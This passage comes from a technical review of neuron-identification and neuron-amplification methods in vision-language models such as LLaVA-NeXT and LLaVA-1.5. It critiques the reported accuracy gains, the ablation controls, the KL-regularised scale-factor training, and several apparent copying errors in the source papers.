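Suppose one neuron makes the list for 180 of the 200 dog images, with an average difference of 4. Then $c = 0.9$, $s = 2$ and the product is 1.8. Another neuron makes the list for 60 images with an average difference of 9, so $c = 0.3$, $s = 3$ and the product is 0.9. If 1.8 is the highest product and the lowest is close to zero, the memberships are 1 and about 0.5. The square root reduces the weight of large differences, which favors neurons that respond moderately to nearly every dog image over those that respond strongly to fewer.

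Finally, the team kept the top 20% of the listed neurons for each object. This left an average of 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, or 0.17% of the total, and 847 in Janus-Pro. Finding the neurons for one object took about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so all 80 objects would take about 22 hours.

### How well the neurons match their objects

Wang and colleagues projected the neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary, as Pan and colleagues had done, and compared the top tokens with the object's name. In LLaVA-NeXT, the new method scored 0.560 on BERTScore, against 0.549 for Pan and colleagues' method and 0.533 for the gradient method. In Janus-Pro, the three scores were within 0.007 of one another, and the new method came last on a second measure of similarity. So the new method matches object names about as well as the older ones. Its advantage is that it also covers names that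 span several tokens, although the match is looser, at 0.411 in LLaVA-NeXT.

The team also compared the regions where the neurons are active with human outlines of the objects. The neurons found by the new method matched the outlines better than those found by either older method. Part of this advantage may arise because the team weighted their own neurons by membership and took a plain average for the others.

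Some neurons are less specific than their labels. Of the top three neurons for "traffic light" in LLaVA-NeXT, one promotes "sign", another "exit", and the third "blue", "yellow", "red" and "green". Amplifying the third could make colour words more likely even when the question is about a car in the same picture. The neurons also rank in similar orders for objects of the same broad kind, such as two animals, so amplifying the "dog" neurons also amplifies many of the "cat" neurons.

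### Neurons for question words

Wang and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to seven question words or phrases: "what", "why", "who", "which", "where", "how" and "how many". They paired an image and a question, such as "What is the boy playing?", with the same image and a statement that has the answer in place of the question word, such as "The boy is playing frisbee". They averaged each neuron's activation over the text tokens and took the difference between the two inputs. With 500 such pairs for each question word, they calculated memberships in the same way as for objects. The sets average 1,022 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 1,588 in Janus-Pro.

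Besides the question word, the two sentences differ in word order, and the question usually ends in a question mark and lacks the word "frisbee". A neuron that responds to questions in general would therefore have a large difference for all seven question words. The procedure has no step to remove such neurons, such as comparing "what" questions with "where" questions, so some of the "what" neurons may respond to questions in general.

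### The amplification rule

To answer a question, the team selected the neuron sets for the objects in the image and for the question word, and changed each activation $a$ to

$$\hat{a} = a\,(1 + \lambda_x \mu_x + \lambda_q \mu_q) .$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the neuron's membership in the object set and $\mu_q$ its membership in the question-word set. The coefficients $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_q$ set the overall strength. For LLaVA-NeXT they were 0.5 and 0.25. A neuron with an activation of 2, an object membership of 0.8 and a question-word membership of 0.4 then gets

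$$\hat{a} = 2\,(1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4) = 2 \times 1.5 = 3 .$$

If the neuron belonged only to the object set, its new activation would be 2.8. Neurons in neither set keep their activation.

For Janus-Pro, both coefficients were 0.02, so the same neuron's activation would rise from 2 to only 2.048. Even a neuron with full membership in both sets is scaled by 1.04, compared with 1.75 in LLaVA-NeXT.

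The formula includes only one object membership, but most photographs contain several objects. Wang and colleagues do not say how they combined the memberships of a neuron that belongs to both the "bed" and the "person" sets, or whether they amplified the neurons at image tokens, text tokens or both.

### Questions made from captions

Besides VQA v2, the team tested both models on COCO-QA, a dataset that Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) introduced in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*. A program generated the questions by rearranging captions of MS COCO photographs. For example, it turns "A man is riding a horse" into "What is the man riding?", with "horse" as the answer. Every answer is a single word. About 70% of the 38,948 test questions ask for an object, 17% for a colour, 7% for a number and 6% for a location.

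Kafle and Kanan (2016), in their review *Visual Question Answering*, found that many of the program's questions are ungrammatical and some are unintelligible. One of the samples Ren and colleagues printed is "How many leftover donuts is the red bicycle holding?". Editing a model's neurons can't reliably correct its answers to unintelligible questions, so the highest achievable score is below 100%.

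COCO-QA also accepts only the word used in the caption, so "bike" is marked wrong if the caption uses "bicycle". VQA v2 gives some credit for any answer written by at least one of the ten people who answered the question.

### Accuracy by question type

The table shows accuracy before and after the team amplified both the object and question-word neurons.

| Questions | LLaVA-NeXT before | After | Change | Janus-Pro before | After | Change |
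|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COCO-QA** | | | | | | |
| what | 66.53 | 66.82 | +0.29 | 57.22 | 57.33 | +0.11 |
| where | 43.50 | 43.54 | +0.04 | 30.02 | 30.35 | +0.33 |
| how many | 72.81 | 72.28 | −0.53 | 71.22 | 71.03 | −0.19 |
| all | 64.51 | 64.74 | +0.23 | 55.01 | 55.12 | +0.11 |
| **VQA v2** | | | | | | |
| what | 57.46 | 57.72 | +0.26 | 50.14 | 50.34 | +0.20 |
| why | 32.96 | 33.01 | +0.05 | 15.34 | 15.72 | +0.38 |
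| who | 62.48 | 62.74 | +0.26 | 47.17 | 47.64 | +0.47 |
| which | 48.92 | 49.12 | +0.20 | 39.54 | 39.72 | +0.18 |
| where | 50.25 | 50.54 | +0.29 | 40.23 | 40.28 | +0.05 |
| how | 43.88 | 43.80 | −0.08 | 31.73 | 31.60 | −0.13 |
| how many | 70.48 | 70.56 | +0.08 | 67.16 | 67.31 | +0.15 |
| all | 58.85 | 59.06 | +0.21 | 51.80 | 51.98 | +0.18 |

Most of the changes are positive, but all are smaller than one point. If the team used the full COCO-QA test set, LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 0.23 points is a net gain of about 90 correct answers out of 38,948. The team reports no flip rate, so we don't know how many answers changed in each direction. A later section discusses whether a gain of this size exceeds random variation.

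The overall COCO-QA scores do not quite match the scores by question type. Weighting LLaVA-NeXT's three scores before the edit by the number of test questions of each type gives an average of 65.5, about one point above the reported 64.51. Janus-Pro's weighted average is 56.5, also above the reported 55.01. The team may have tested a different mix of questions. The gains hardly depend on the mix. With the same weights, LLaVA-NeXT's gain is 0.22 points.

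In both models, accuracy fell on the "how many" questions in COCO-QA. In LLaVA-NeXT, amplifying only the object neurons left this score unchanged at 72.81, while amplifying only the question-word neurons lowered it to 72.39. Amplifying the neurons selected for "how many" therefore made the model slightly worse at those questions. One possible reason is that these neurons help the model answer with a number, which it presumably does already, but contain little information about which number. However, the largest fall is a net loss of only about 15 of the 2,755 answers, and the "how many" score on VQA v2 rose slightly.

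Wang and colleagues also print four questions that LLaVA-NeXT answered correctly only after the edit. One asks for the colour of a bed. The unedited model answered "black", but it correctly answered "purple" once the neurons for "what", "bed" and "person" were amplified. In another, the model's count of dogs changed from four to the correct five. They do not print any answers that the edit made wrong, although the lower "how many" score on COCO-QA shows that there were some.

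### The comparison with a fixed membership

To test whether the fuzzy memberships matter, the team repeated the experiment with a membership of 0.5 for every neuron in a set. The results for LLaVA-NeXT are below.

| Amplified neurons | Membership | COCO-QA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 64.51 | 58.85 |
| objects | fuzzy | 64.59 | 58.92 |
| question words | fuzzy | 64.59 | 58.96 |
| both | fuzzy | 64.74 | 59.06 |
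| objects | fixed | 64.36 | 58.75 |
| question words | fixed | 62.29 | 58.79 |
| both | fixed | 62.11 | 58.66 |

With fixed memberships for both sets, the COCO-QA score fell to 62.11, 2.4 points below the unedited model's. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for the fuzzy memberships, but the fixed setting probably also made the edit much stronger.

Each image adds 100 neurons to the list, so the response stabilities of all neurons for an object add up to 100. The 601 neurons that the team kept therefore have an average stability of at most 100/601, or about 0.17. If the top neuron appears for nearly every image and the mean activation deltas are similar, the average membership is also no more than about 0.17. With $\lambda_x = 0.5$, an average membership of 0.17 gives an average scale factor of about 1.08. The fixed setting gives every neuron a factor of 1.25, so it increases the activations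 by about three times as much.

The gap is larger for question words. The same calculation with 1,022 neurons gives an average membership of at most about 0.10 and an average factor of about 1.02. The fixed setting uses 1.125, so it increases activations about five times as much. Fixing the memberships of the question-word neurons alone lowered the COCO-QA score to 62.29, which accounts for almost all of the drop.

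We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the memberships identify the right neurons to amplify most or the fixed edit was too strong. The team could have separated these explanations by shuffling the memberships among the neurons of each set, which keeps the average factor the same, or by choosing new coefficients for the fixed setting. In Janus-Pro, where both edits are tiny, the fixed setting barely changed accuracy, which went from 55.01 to 54.96 on COCO-QA and from 51.80 to 51.83 on VQA v2.

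On "what" questions, the fixed question-word edit lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score by 2.14 points on COCO-QA but only 0.04 on VQA v2, even though the neurons and factors were the same and both datasets use MS COCO photographs. A likely explanation is that the datasets score answers differently. If the edit made the model write "bike" more often where it had written "bicycle", COCO-QA would count many of these answers as wrong, while VQA v2 would still accept most of them. The drop on COCO-QA could then be largely a change in wording, which a list of the changed answers would confirm or rule out.

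### The source of the object labels

The rule requires a list of the objects in each image, and Wang and colleagues do not say where they got it. The human annotations of MS COCO are the most obvious source, since they cover exactly these 80 categories and both datasets use MS COCO photographs. The printed examples are compatible with this. For the question about the colour of the bed, which doesn't mention a person, the team also amplified the "person" neurons.

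If the team did use the annotations, the edited model received information that the unedited model lacked. This matters most on COCO-QA, where 70% of the questions have an object as their answer. If a photograph's labels are "person" and "frisbee" and the question is "What is the boy playing?", then amplifying the neurons for both labels favours the correct answer over everything that isn't in the picture. In one printed example, the question is which fruit is lying on top. The team amplified the neurons for "apple", "banana" and "bowl", which narrowed the choice without singling out the banana, and the answer changed from "apple" to the correct "banana".

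A fair comparison would give the unedited model the same list of objects in its prompt. Another useful test would be to take the labels from an object detector, as anyone would have to do with a new photograph.

Amplifying the object neurons alone raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on COCO-QA's "what" questions by only 0.13 points. If the labels came from human annotators, the edit made very little use of them.

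### The choice of coefficients

Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the coefficients. The object coefficient is 25 times as large for LLaVA-NeXT as for Janus-Pro, which suggests that they tried several values for each model. If they compared them on the test questions and kept the best, the reported gain is probably too high. Even an edit with no real benefit would raise the score at some values and lower it at others, so the best one would look like a small improvement. The usual remedy is to choose the coefficients on one set of questions and report the accuracy on another.

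The very small coefficients for Janus-Pro are informative in themselves. If stronger amplification had helped, the team would presumably have used it.

### Behaviour outside the two benchmarks

The team measured only accuracy on the seven question types. This leaves out the yes-or-no questions in VQA v2, since those usually begin with words such as "is" or "does". Kafle and Kanan report that about 38% of the questions in the first version of the dataset had "yes" or "no" as their answer. Testing these questions could also reveal side effects. For example, amplifying the "dog" neurons because a dog is in the picture might make the model more likely to answer "yes" when the user asks whether there is a cat.

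Captions and text-only questions are also missing. The object neurons would not be amplified in a conversation without images, because there would be no labels to select them. But the "what" neurons would be amplified for "What is the capital of France?" just as they would for a question about a photograph.

Similar side effects have appeared in a text-only model. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, looked for GPT-2 neurons that are more active on arithmetic than on ordinary text. Amplifying 15 of them by a factor of 2.5 lowered a measure of the model's fluency in poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in a later layer had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the layers, since a change in an early layer affects every layer after it.

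### Why ablation costs more than amplification gains

Wang and colleagues also set the object and question-word neurons to zero in LLaVA-NeXT and tested it on COCO-QA. Ablating fewer than 1% of the neurons lowered performance by around 10%, while ablating the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. They do not say whether the 10% is relative or absolute. The loss is about 6.5 points if relative and 10 points if absolute, which is roughly 30 to 40 times the gain from amplification.

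For several reasons, amplifying neurons won't necessarily help much, even if removing them does a lot of damage.

One is the size of the edit. Ablation removes all of a neuron's activation, whereas amplification, by the estimates above, added on average about 8% for object neurons and 2% for question-word neurons. If accuracy changed in proportion to the activations, a loss of 6.5 to 10 points from ablation would correspond to a gain of between 0.1 and 0.8 points from amplification, which includes the reported gain of 0.23.

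The asymmetry remains, though it is much smaller, when the two edits are equally large. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared such edits in three text-only models on four kinds of multiple-choice question. For each kind, they used gradients to find 100 "good" neurons that raise the probability of the correct option, then either set those neurons' activations to zero or doubled them. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the four kinds of question.

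| Model | Good neurons set to zero | Good neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42.1% | +14.3% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | +19.3% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −22.8% | +7.9% |

Here the loss is between two and three times the gain. Doubling the activations of 100 random neurons raised accuracy by 0.7% at most. These results show that amplification can produce sizeable gains on some tasks. However, Li and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on the correct answer, while Wang and colleagues chose neurons that respond to an object or a question word.

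#### Active neurons and correct answers

Part of the remaining asymmetry comes from where the neurons are active. For example, a model might have to choose between "dog" and "cat" for two photographs of dogs. In the first, the dog is easy to see, and the dog neurons add 3 to the score of "dog", which leads "cat" by 2. In the second, the dog is half hidden, the dog neurons add only 0.5, and "dog" trails "cat" by 1.

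Ablating the neurons removes their contributions. In the first photograph, this moves "dog" from 2 ahead to 1 behind, so the model loses a correct answer. Doubling their activations puts "dog" 5 ahead in the first photograph, which the model already answered correctly. In the second, "dog" still trails by 0.5, so the answer remains wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 0% with ablation and stays at 50% with doubling, even though both edits change the contributions by the same amount. The scale factor would have to exceed 3 to correct the second answer.

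This is likely to be common with scale factors, because they increase a neuron's activation most where it is already high. For an object neuron, those are often images in which the model recognises the object without scaling.

Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-2 to classify 200 reviews as positive or negative. They sorted the reviews by how strongly the model favoured one label over the other. On the 45 most confident answers, accuracy stayed at 84.4% in all 60 amplification settings they tried. On the 66 least confident, it rose from 34.8% by as much as 59.1 points, with scale factors of around 12. This gain may be misleading, because they had separate neurons for positive and negative reviews and do not explain how they chose which to amplify for a given review. If they used the correct label, the edit gave the model the answer. The result for confident answers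 is still useful, because seven of the 45 were wrong and no setting reduced that number.

Amplification also has less room to raise accuracy than ablation has to lower it. LLaVA-NeXT answered 64.5% of the COCO-QA questions correctly, and ablation could in principle turn all of those answers into errors. Amplification can only help with the other 35.5%. Some of these questions are unintelligible, some have an answer that differs from the caption only in wording, and in others the image encoder may have missed the object.

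#### Damage from the edit itself

Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which is the loss of that information, from spoofing, in which the new value gives later layers misleading information. Spoofing occurs when the new value resembles the value for a different input or conflicts with the other activations. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually near 5, a value of zero is itself a strong signal.

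To estimate the size of this effect, they used the constant that did the least harm instead of zero. This constant contains no information about the input either, so any further harm from using zero must be due to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 on sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero. The components were whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads, so the figure for single neurons may differ. But the result shows that most of the damage from setting something to zero need not come from lost information.

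Amplification can also push activations to values that the later layers rarely received in training. The resulting disruption would increase the loss from ablation but reduce the gain from amplification, so the two results would differ in size even if the neurons' information were equally useful in both directions.

#### The random neurons

The random-neuron control is as easy to pass here as it was in Pan and colleagues' experiment, because Wang and colleagues selected neurons by the raw difference in activation, which favours neurons with large activations. *Calibrated concept profiles*, a 2026 analysis of language-model neurons, states that ablation also favours such neurons.

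A better control would remove the same total amount as the edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one for sparse autoencoder features. This control adds random features to a set until their combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same length as that of the features under test. Comparing the two sets then shows whether the effect depends on which features the edit removes, and not just on how much it removes.

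Even a matched control would not rule out general damage, which was also a concern with the ablations in GPT-J. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that ablating a small number of critical neurons in the feed-forward blocks of vision-language models makes them fail at both understanding images and producing fluent text. If the neurons for "dog" or "what" include a few of these critical neurons, there is no particular reason to expect that amplifying them would improve answers about dogs.

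A direct test of specificity is to ablate the neurons for one task and measure performance on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) did this for six tasks in text-only models. When the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, those found by one of the two selection methods were hardly specific, and removing a task's own components lowered performance by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. Individual neurons were much more specific, with performance falling far more when a task's own neurons were removed than when another task's were. The neurons for "dog" may well be specific to dogs, but to find out, Wang and colleagues would have had to ablate them and ask about photographs without dogs.

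## Learning a scale factor for each neuron

Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculated each neuron's scale factor from its response to an object or a question word. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) instead learned the factors from examples, adjusting them until the model's answers improved. Their method, HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation and Steering), raised VQA accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL. These gains are about ten times those from the calculated factors, but the two methods were tested on different questions.

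Learned scale factors go back at least to 2024, when Stoehr, Du and colleagues used them in text-only models such as GPT-2 (*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*). They scaled whole activation vectors, not single neurons, to switch the model between a right and a wrong answer, such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in". Their training objective penalized changes to the probabilities of other words, and HONES uses a similar penalty.

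### Four tasks on the same photographs

HONES covers VQA, text reading, captioning and retrieval. In text reading, the model transcribes the text inside a blue box. In retrieval, it has to pick the right caption for a photograph from 50 candidates. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether each candidate describes the photograph, and the team ranks the candidates by the probability of "Yes".

All four tasks use the same 12,000 MS COCO photographs. The team used 7,000 to find the neurons, 2,000 to learn the factors and 3,000 to test them. Only the instruction changes, so differences between tasks can't come from differences between images, as they could in Huo and colleagues' comparison of five question sets.

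### Finding the attention heads

An attention layer has several heads, each carrying its own information between tokens. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. To find which heads a task depends on, the team replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer. The head's importance $S_h$ is the average drop in the task score, such as VQA accuracy. They kept the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5 and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL, because disrupting more heads did little further damage.

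Replacing a head's output with an average of other heads' outputs is milder than setting it to zero, but it can still distort the results. Each head's output passes through that head's own weights before it reaches the residual stream, and an average of other heads' outputs may be meaningless after passing through those weights. Some heads could look important because the substitute gives later layers false information, which is the spoofing problem that Li and Janson described. The head's own average output over many photographs would be a safer substitute.

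The procedure comes from *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025), which rescaled the heads themselves. Amplifying helpful heads and suppressing harmful ones raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84.7% to 89.5%. Wang, Hu and Jiang had chosen the heads using the same questions, but the gain was about as large when they chose them using only a fifth of the questions.

### Scoring the neurons

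HONES then measures how much each neuron pushes the model towards the correct answer $y$. Its contribution score, $c = a\,(w \cdot u_y)$, is almost the same as Pan and colleagues' score, but replaces the vector of a single token with $u_y$, the average of the stored vectors of all the answer's tokens, rescaled to length 1. For captions, rarer words get more weight in $u_y$.

The new step is to disrupt each important head $h$ in turn and recalculate the contribution, which gives $c_h$. The neuron's final score is

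$$I = \sum_h \omega_h \cdot \text{average of } \max(0,\; c - c_h), \qquad \omega_h = \frac{S_h}{\sum_{h'} S_{h'}} .$$

Suppose the answer is "purple" and two heads matter, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. One neuron contributes 2.0, or 1.9 when either head is disrupted, so its score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1. Another neuron contributes 0.9, which falls to 0.2 when the first head is disrupted and doesn't change when the second head is. Its score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it ranks higher. The first neuron might promote "purple" whenever a question asks for a colour, while the other depends on information that a head has brought in, possibly from the image.

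Disrupting a head can't affect neurons in earlier layers, so the score is zero for any neuron that comes before all the important heads. The method must therefore partly explain why most of the selected neurons are in layers 10 to 20 or above 25. Like Pan and colleagues' score, this score also misses neurons that are active only at image tokens.

The formula also sets negative changes to zero before averaging. If a neuron's contribution falls by 1 on half of the photographs and rises by 1 on the other half, the average change is zero, but the average in the formula is 0.5. This favours neurons with large and variable contributions, and ablating those neurons is likely to do a lot of damage whether or not they depend on the heads.

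HONES is fairly fast because it needs only one pass through the model for each head, plus one without any disruption. On LLaVA-1.5, it took 8.3 seconds per question, compared with 46.5 seconds for QRNCA, a gradient-based method.

### Ablating the top 1%

The team ablated the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5, and compared the effect with ablating 1% chosen in other ways. The table shows the relative drop in VQA accuracy.

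| Neurons ablated | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| QRNCA | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| most often active | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| highest average activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| HONES without heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| random neurons | 0.85% | 2.45% |

Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 47.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.5% to 42.9% in Qwen2.5-VL. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it fell by 24.2%, compared with 0.95% for random neurons.

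Random neurons are again a weak baseline, because most of them are probably not very active. The comparison with random heads is more informative, because it uses the same formula and so should be similarly biased toward large contributions. With random heads, the drop is only about a third as large, so choosing the right heads helps find neurons that matter for VQA.

The team also tested an entropy score, which it attributes to Huo and colleagues. Ablating the neurons selected with this score lowered VQA accuracy by only 3.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and raised it by 2.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. However, the score is highest for neurons active on about half of the inputs from a single task. Huo and colleagues selected neurons with low entropy across several domains, so the result is weak evidence about their method.

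For text reading, three of the comparison methods have exactly the same drops in both models (10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87%), which is almost certainly a copying error.

### Neurons shared between tasks

The team had a list of the top 1% of neurons for each of the four tasks, and grouped the neurons by which lists they appeared on. Most were on only one list. The team then ablated each group separately. For each task, the table compares the neurons found only on that task's list with the shared group whose ablation hurt performance on that task the most.

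| Task | Most damaging shared group | LLaVA-1.5: shared | LLaVA-1.5: own list only | Qwen2.5-VL: shared | Qwen2.5-VL: own list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | VQA + retrieval | 10.7% | 5.9% | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| text reading | VQA + text reading | 9.8% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| captioning | VQA + text reading + captioning | 14.3% | 6.2% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| retrieval | VQA + retrieval | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.8% |

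In every row, the neurons shared by a group of tasks that includes VQA matter more than the task-specific ones. Ablating random sets of the same size lowered performance by at most 2.3%. The neurons on all four lists were not especially important, since ablating them lowered VQA accuracy by 1.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. Wang, Hu and Jiang conclude that VQA neurons act as a hub for the other tasks.

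Some of the overlap between VQA and retrieval may come from their shared answers. The correct answer in retrieval is always "Yes" or "No", as it is for many VQA questions, so a neuron that promotes "yes" could rank highly on both lists without carrying any information about the objects in the picture. In one retrieval example, however, ablating the shared group lowers the scores of "trains" and "tracks", so some of these neurons probably do carry such information. Splitting the VQA results by question type would show how much of the 10.7% comes from yes-or-no questions.

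The overlap also depends on the photographs, all of which contain text. When the team painted over the text, ablating the group shared by VQA, text reading and captioning cut LLaVA-1.5's captioning score by 4.4% instead of 14.3%. Ablating the group shared by only VQA and captioning cut the score by 11.0%, up from 5.0%.

The team repeated the ablations on three other datasets to test whether the pattern holds there. The reported drops for the most damaging groups are 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%. These are exactly the drops reported for Qwen2.5-VL in the first experiment, where the team ablated the whole top 1% for each task. This looks like another copying error, so the figures are not good evidence that the pattern generalises.

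### The training objective

For scaling, the team used only neurons from the most damaging shared group, so the neurons it scaled for VQA are ones that also rank in the top 1% for retrieval. Each neuron $i$ gets its own factor $\lambda_i$, which changes its activation from $a_i$ to $\lambda_i a_i$. All of the model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts the factors to minimise

$$\text{average of } \Big[ L(y) + \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\lambda) \Big]$$

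over the 2,000 tuning examples. Here $L(y)$ is the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-token answer is $-\ln p_\lambda(y)$, so it is small when the edited model gives the correct answer a high probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's word probabilities $p$ and the edited model's probabilities $p_\lambda$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\lambda) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p_\lambda(v)} .$$

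It is zero if the two models give every word $v$ the same probability. It is large if the edited model gives a very low probability to a word that was likely under the original model.

The purple shirt example shows how this limits the edit. Suppose the original model gives "black" a probability of 0.50 and "purple" 0.40. The table compares a mild and a strong edit, with $\beta = 1$.

| | black | purple | other words | $L$(purple) | KL | Total |
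|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| mild edit | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| strong edit | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.83 | 1.85 |

Both edits correct the answer. Training without the KL term would lead to the strong edit, but adding the term gives the mild edit the lowest total loss. The KL term also penalizes scale factors that change answers the original model was confident about, whether or not those answers were right.

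How much the term limits the edit depends on $\beta$. In this example, the strong edit has the better objective value if $\beta$ is below about 0.37. Wang, Hu and Jiang don't report the value of $\beta$ they used.

### Accuracy after scaling

The team compared the learned factors with simpler edits to the same neurons and with learned factors for random neurons. The table gives VQA accuracy.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
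|---|---|---|
| none | 65.20 | 67.50 |
| every neuron doubled | 66.10 | 67.73 |
| one factor for all neurons, chosen by search | 66.60 | 68.03 |
| learned factors, random neurons | 65.30 | 67.60 |
| learned factors, no KL term | 65.80 | 67.90 |
| learned factors with KL term | 67.33 | 69.07 |

A single factor found by search achieves about two-thirds of the full gain in LLaVA-1.5 and a third in Qwen2.5-VL. Learning a separate factor for each neuron improves on this only with the KL term. Without that term, the learned factors do worse than the single factor, even though training could have set them all to its value. The most likely reason is that they overfit the 2,000 tuning examples.

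The KL term restrains the edit and also raises accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The higher accuracy isn't evidence that the edit has fewer side effects on other tasks.

The random neurons are a weak control here too. A stronger test would be to learn scale factors for the neurons that HONES selects when it uses random heads. The team also tried LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. They say it did not work well with so little data, but give no figures.

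#### How many answers changed

To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeatedly drew 500 test questions at random and compared the edited and unedited LLaVA-1.5 on them. The average gain was 2.15 points, with a standard deviation of 1.00. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a gain of 2.15 standard deviations corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. In the comparison with doubling, the average difference was 1.25 points, with a standard deviation of 0.96, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2.

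However, the evidence is stronger than it appears from these samples. The full test set has 3,000 questions, so the standard deviation of its average should be about 0.41 points, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$. The gain over the unedited model is roughly five times that, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions.

Wang, Hu and Jiang don't report what share of answers changed, but the standard deviation allows a rough estimate. For an average over 500 questions to have a standard deviation of 0.01, the change in score on a single question must have a variance of 500 × 0.01² = 0.05. If every changed answer went from no marks to full marks or the reverse, about 5% of the 3,000 answers changed, with around 108 getting better and 43 getting worse. VQA v2 also gives partial marks, so the true number is probably higher.

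#### A low starting score

LLaVA-1.5 starts from 65.2% here, far below the 78.5% that its developers reported on VQA v2. This is surprising because the photographs come from the part of MS COCO that VQA v2 uses for training. They may be harder than average, since they all contain text. The prompt could also lower the score. HONES uses an instruction to answer "briefly using one or a few words", while the developers asked for a single word or phrase, and longer answers are less likely to match exactly.

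The factors were learned from human answers, so some of the gain could come from matching the form of those answers more closely. Repeating the test with the developers' prompt would show how much of the gain comes from this.

### Transfer to GQA

The team then tested the edited models on GQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning about the objects in an image. With the factors learned on MS COCO, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 63.2% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-VL, only about a quarter of the original gain.

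Next, they kept the same neurons but relearned the factors on 20% of the GQA questions. On the remaining 80%, accuracy was 62.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and 64.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. Relearning factors for random neurons made no difference.

The choice of neurons therefore seems to transfer better than the scale factors. Most of the factors' gain on MS COCO must depend on something specific to that dataset, such as the wording of its questions, their usual answers or the photographs. To get most of the benefit of HONES on a new kind of question, someone would need labelled examples of that kind.

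### Effects on the other three tasks

Wang, Hu and Jiang write that scaling only a subset of neurons "reduces unintended cross-task interference", but they do not test this in the paper or its appendices. They tested each set of factors only on the task they had learned it for, including in the transfer experiments. The commands in the project's code repository also run one task at a time. It is therefore unknown whether the VQA factors make captioning, text reading or retrieval worse.

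Scaling neurons for VQA probably also affects retrieval, because the scaled neurons come from a group whose ablation lowers retrieval performance by 6.3% in LLaVA-1.5. The effect could be positive, since both tasks depend on these neurons. Side effects on captioning and text reading are harder to predict, because the team reports the effect of ablating a shared group only on the tasks in that group.

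Improving one task could also worsen another. When the team ablated the neurons that were only on Qwen2.5-VL's text-reading list, VQA accuracy rose by 3.4%. Amplifying those neurons to improve text reading might therefore lower VQA accuracy.

Using each set of factors only for its own task would avoid some of these problems, but a request can belong to more than one task. For example, answering "What does the sign say?" is both VQA and text reading.

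#### Does the KL term protect other tasks?

The team calculated the KL term only on examples from the task being tuned, so if the VQA factors change the model's captions but not its VQA answers, the penalty is zero. The term can protect captioning only if edits that change VQA answers less also tend to change captions less.

Research on fine-tuning has tested a similar idea, which is relevant here because a fixed scale factor is equivalent to a change in the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much performance a model loses on other tasks. The divergence explained 96% of the variance in this drop for a small image classifier and 71% for language models.

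Later results are less encouraging. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of only 0.52, and some models with a larger divergence lost less. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each comparison included only six models. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested a KL penalty directly, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction. A weak penalty hardly reduced the losses on other tasks, and a stronger one could hold back learning without preventing those losses.

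A penalty on the other tasks' own examples has a firmer basis. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved that

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \overline{\text{KL}}} ,$$

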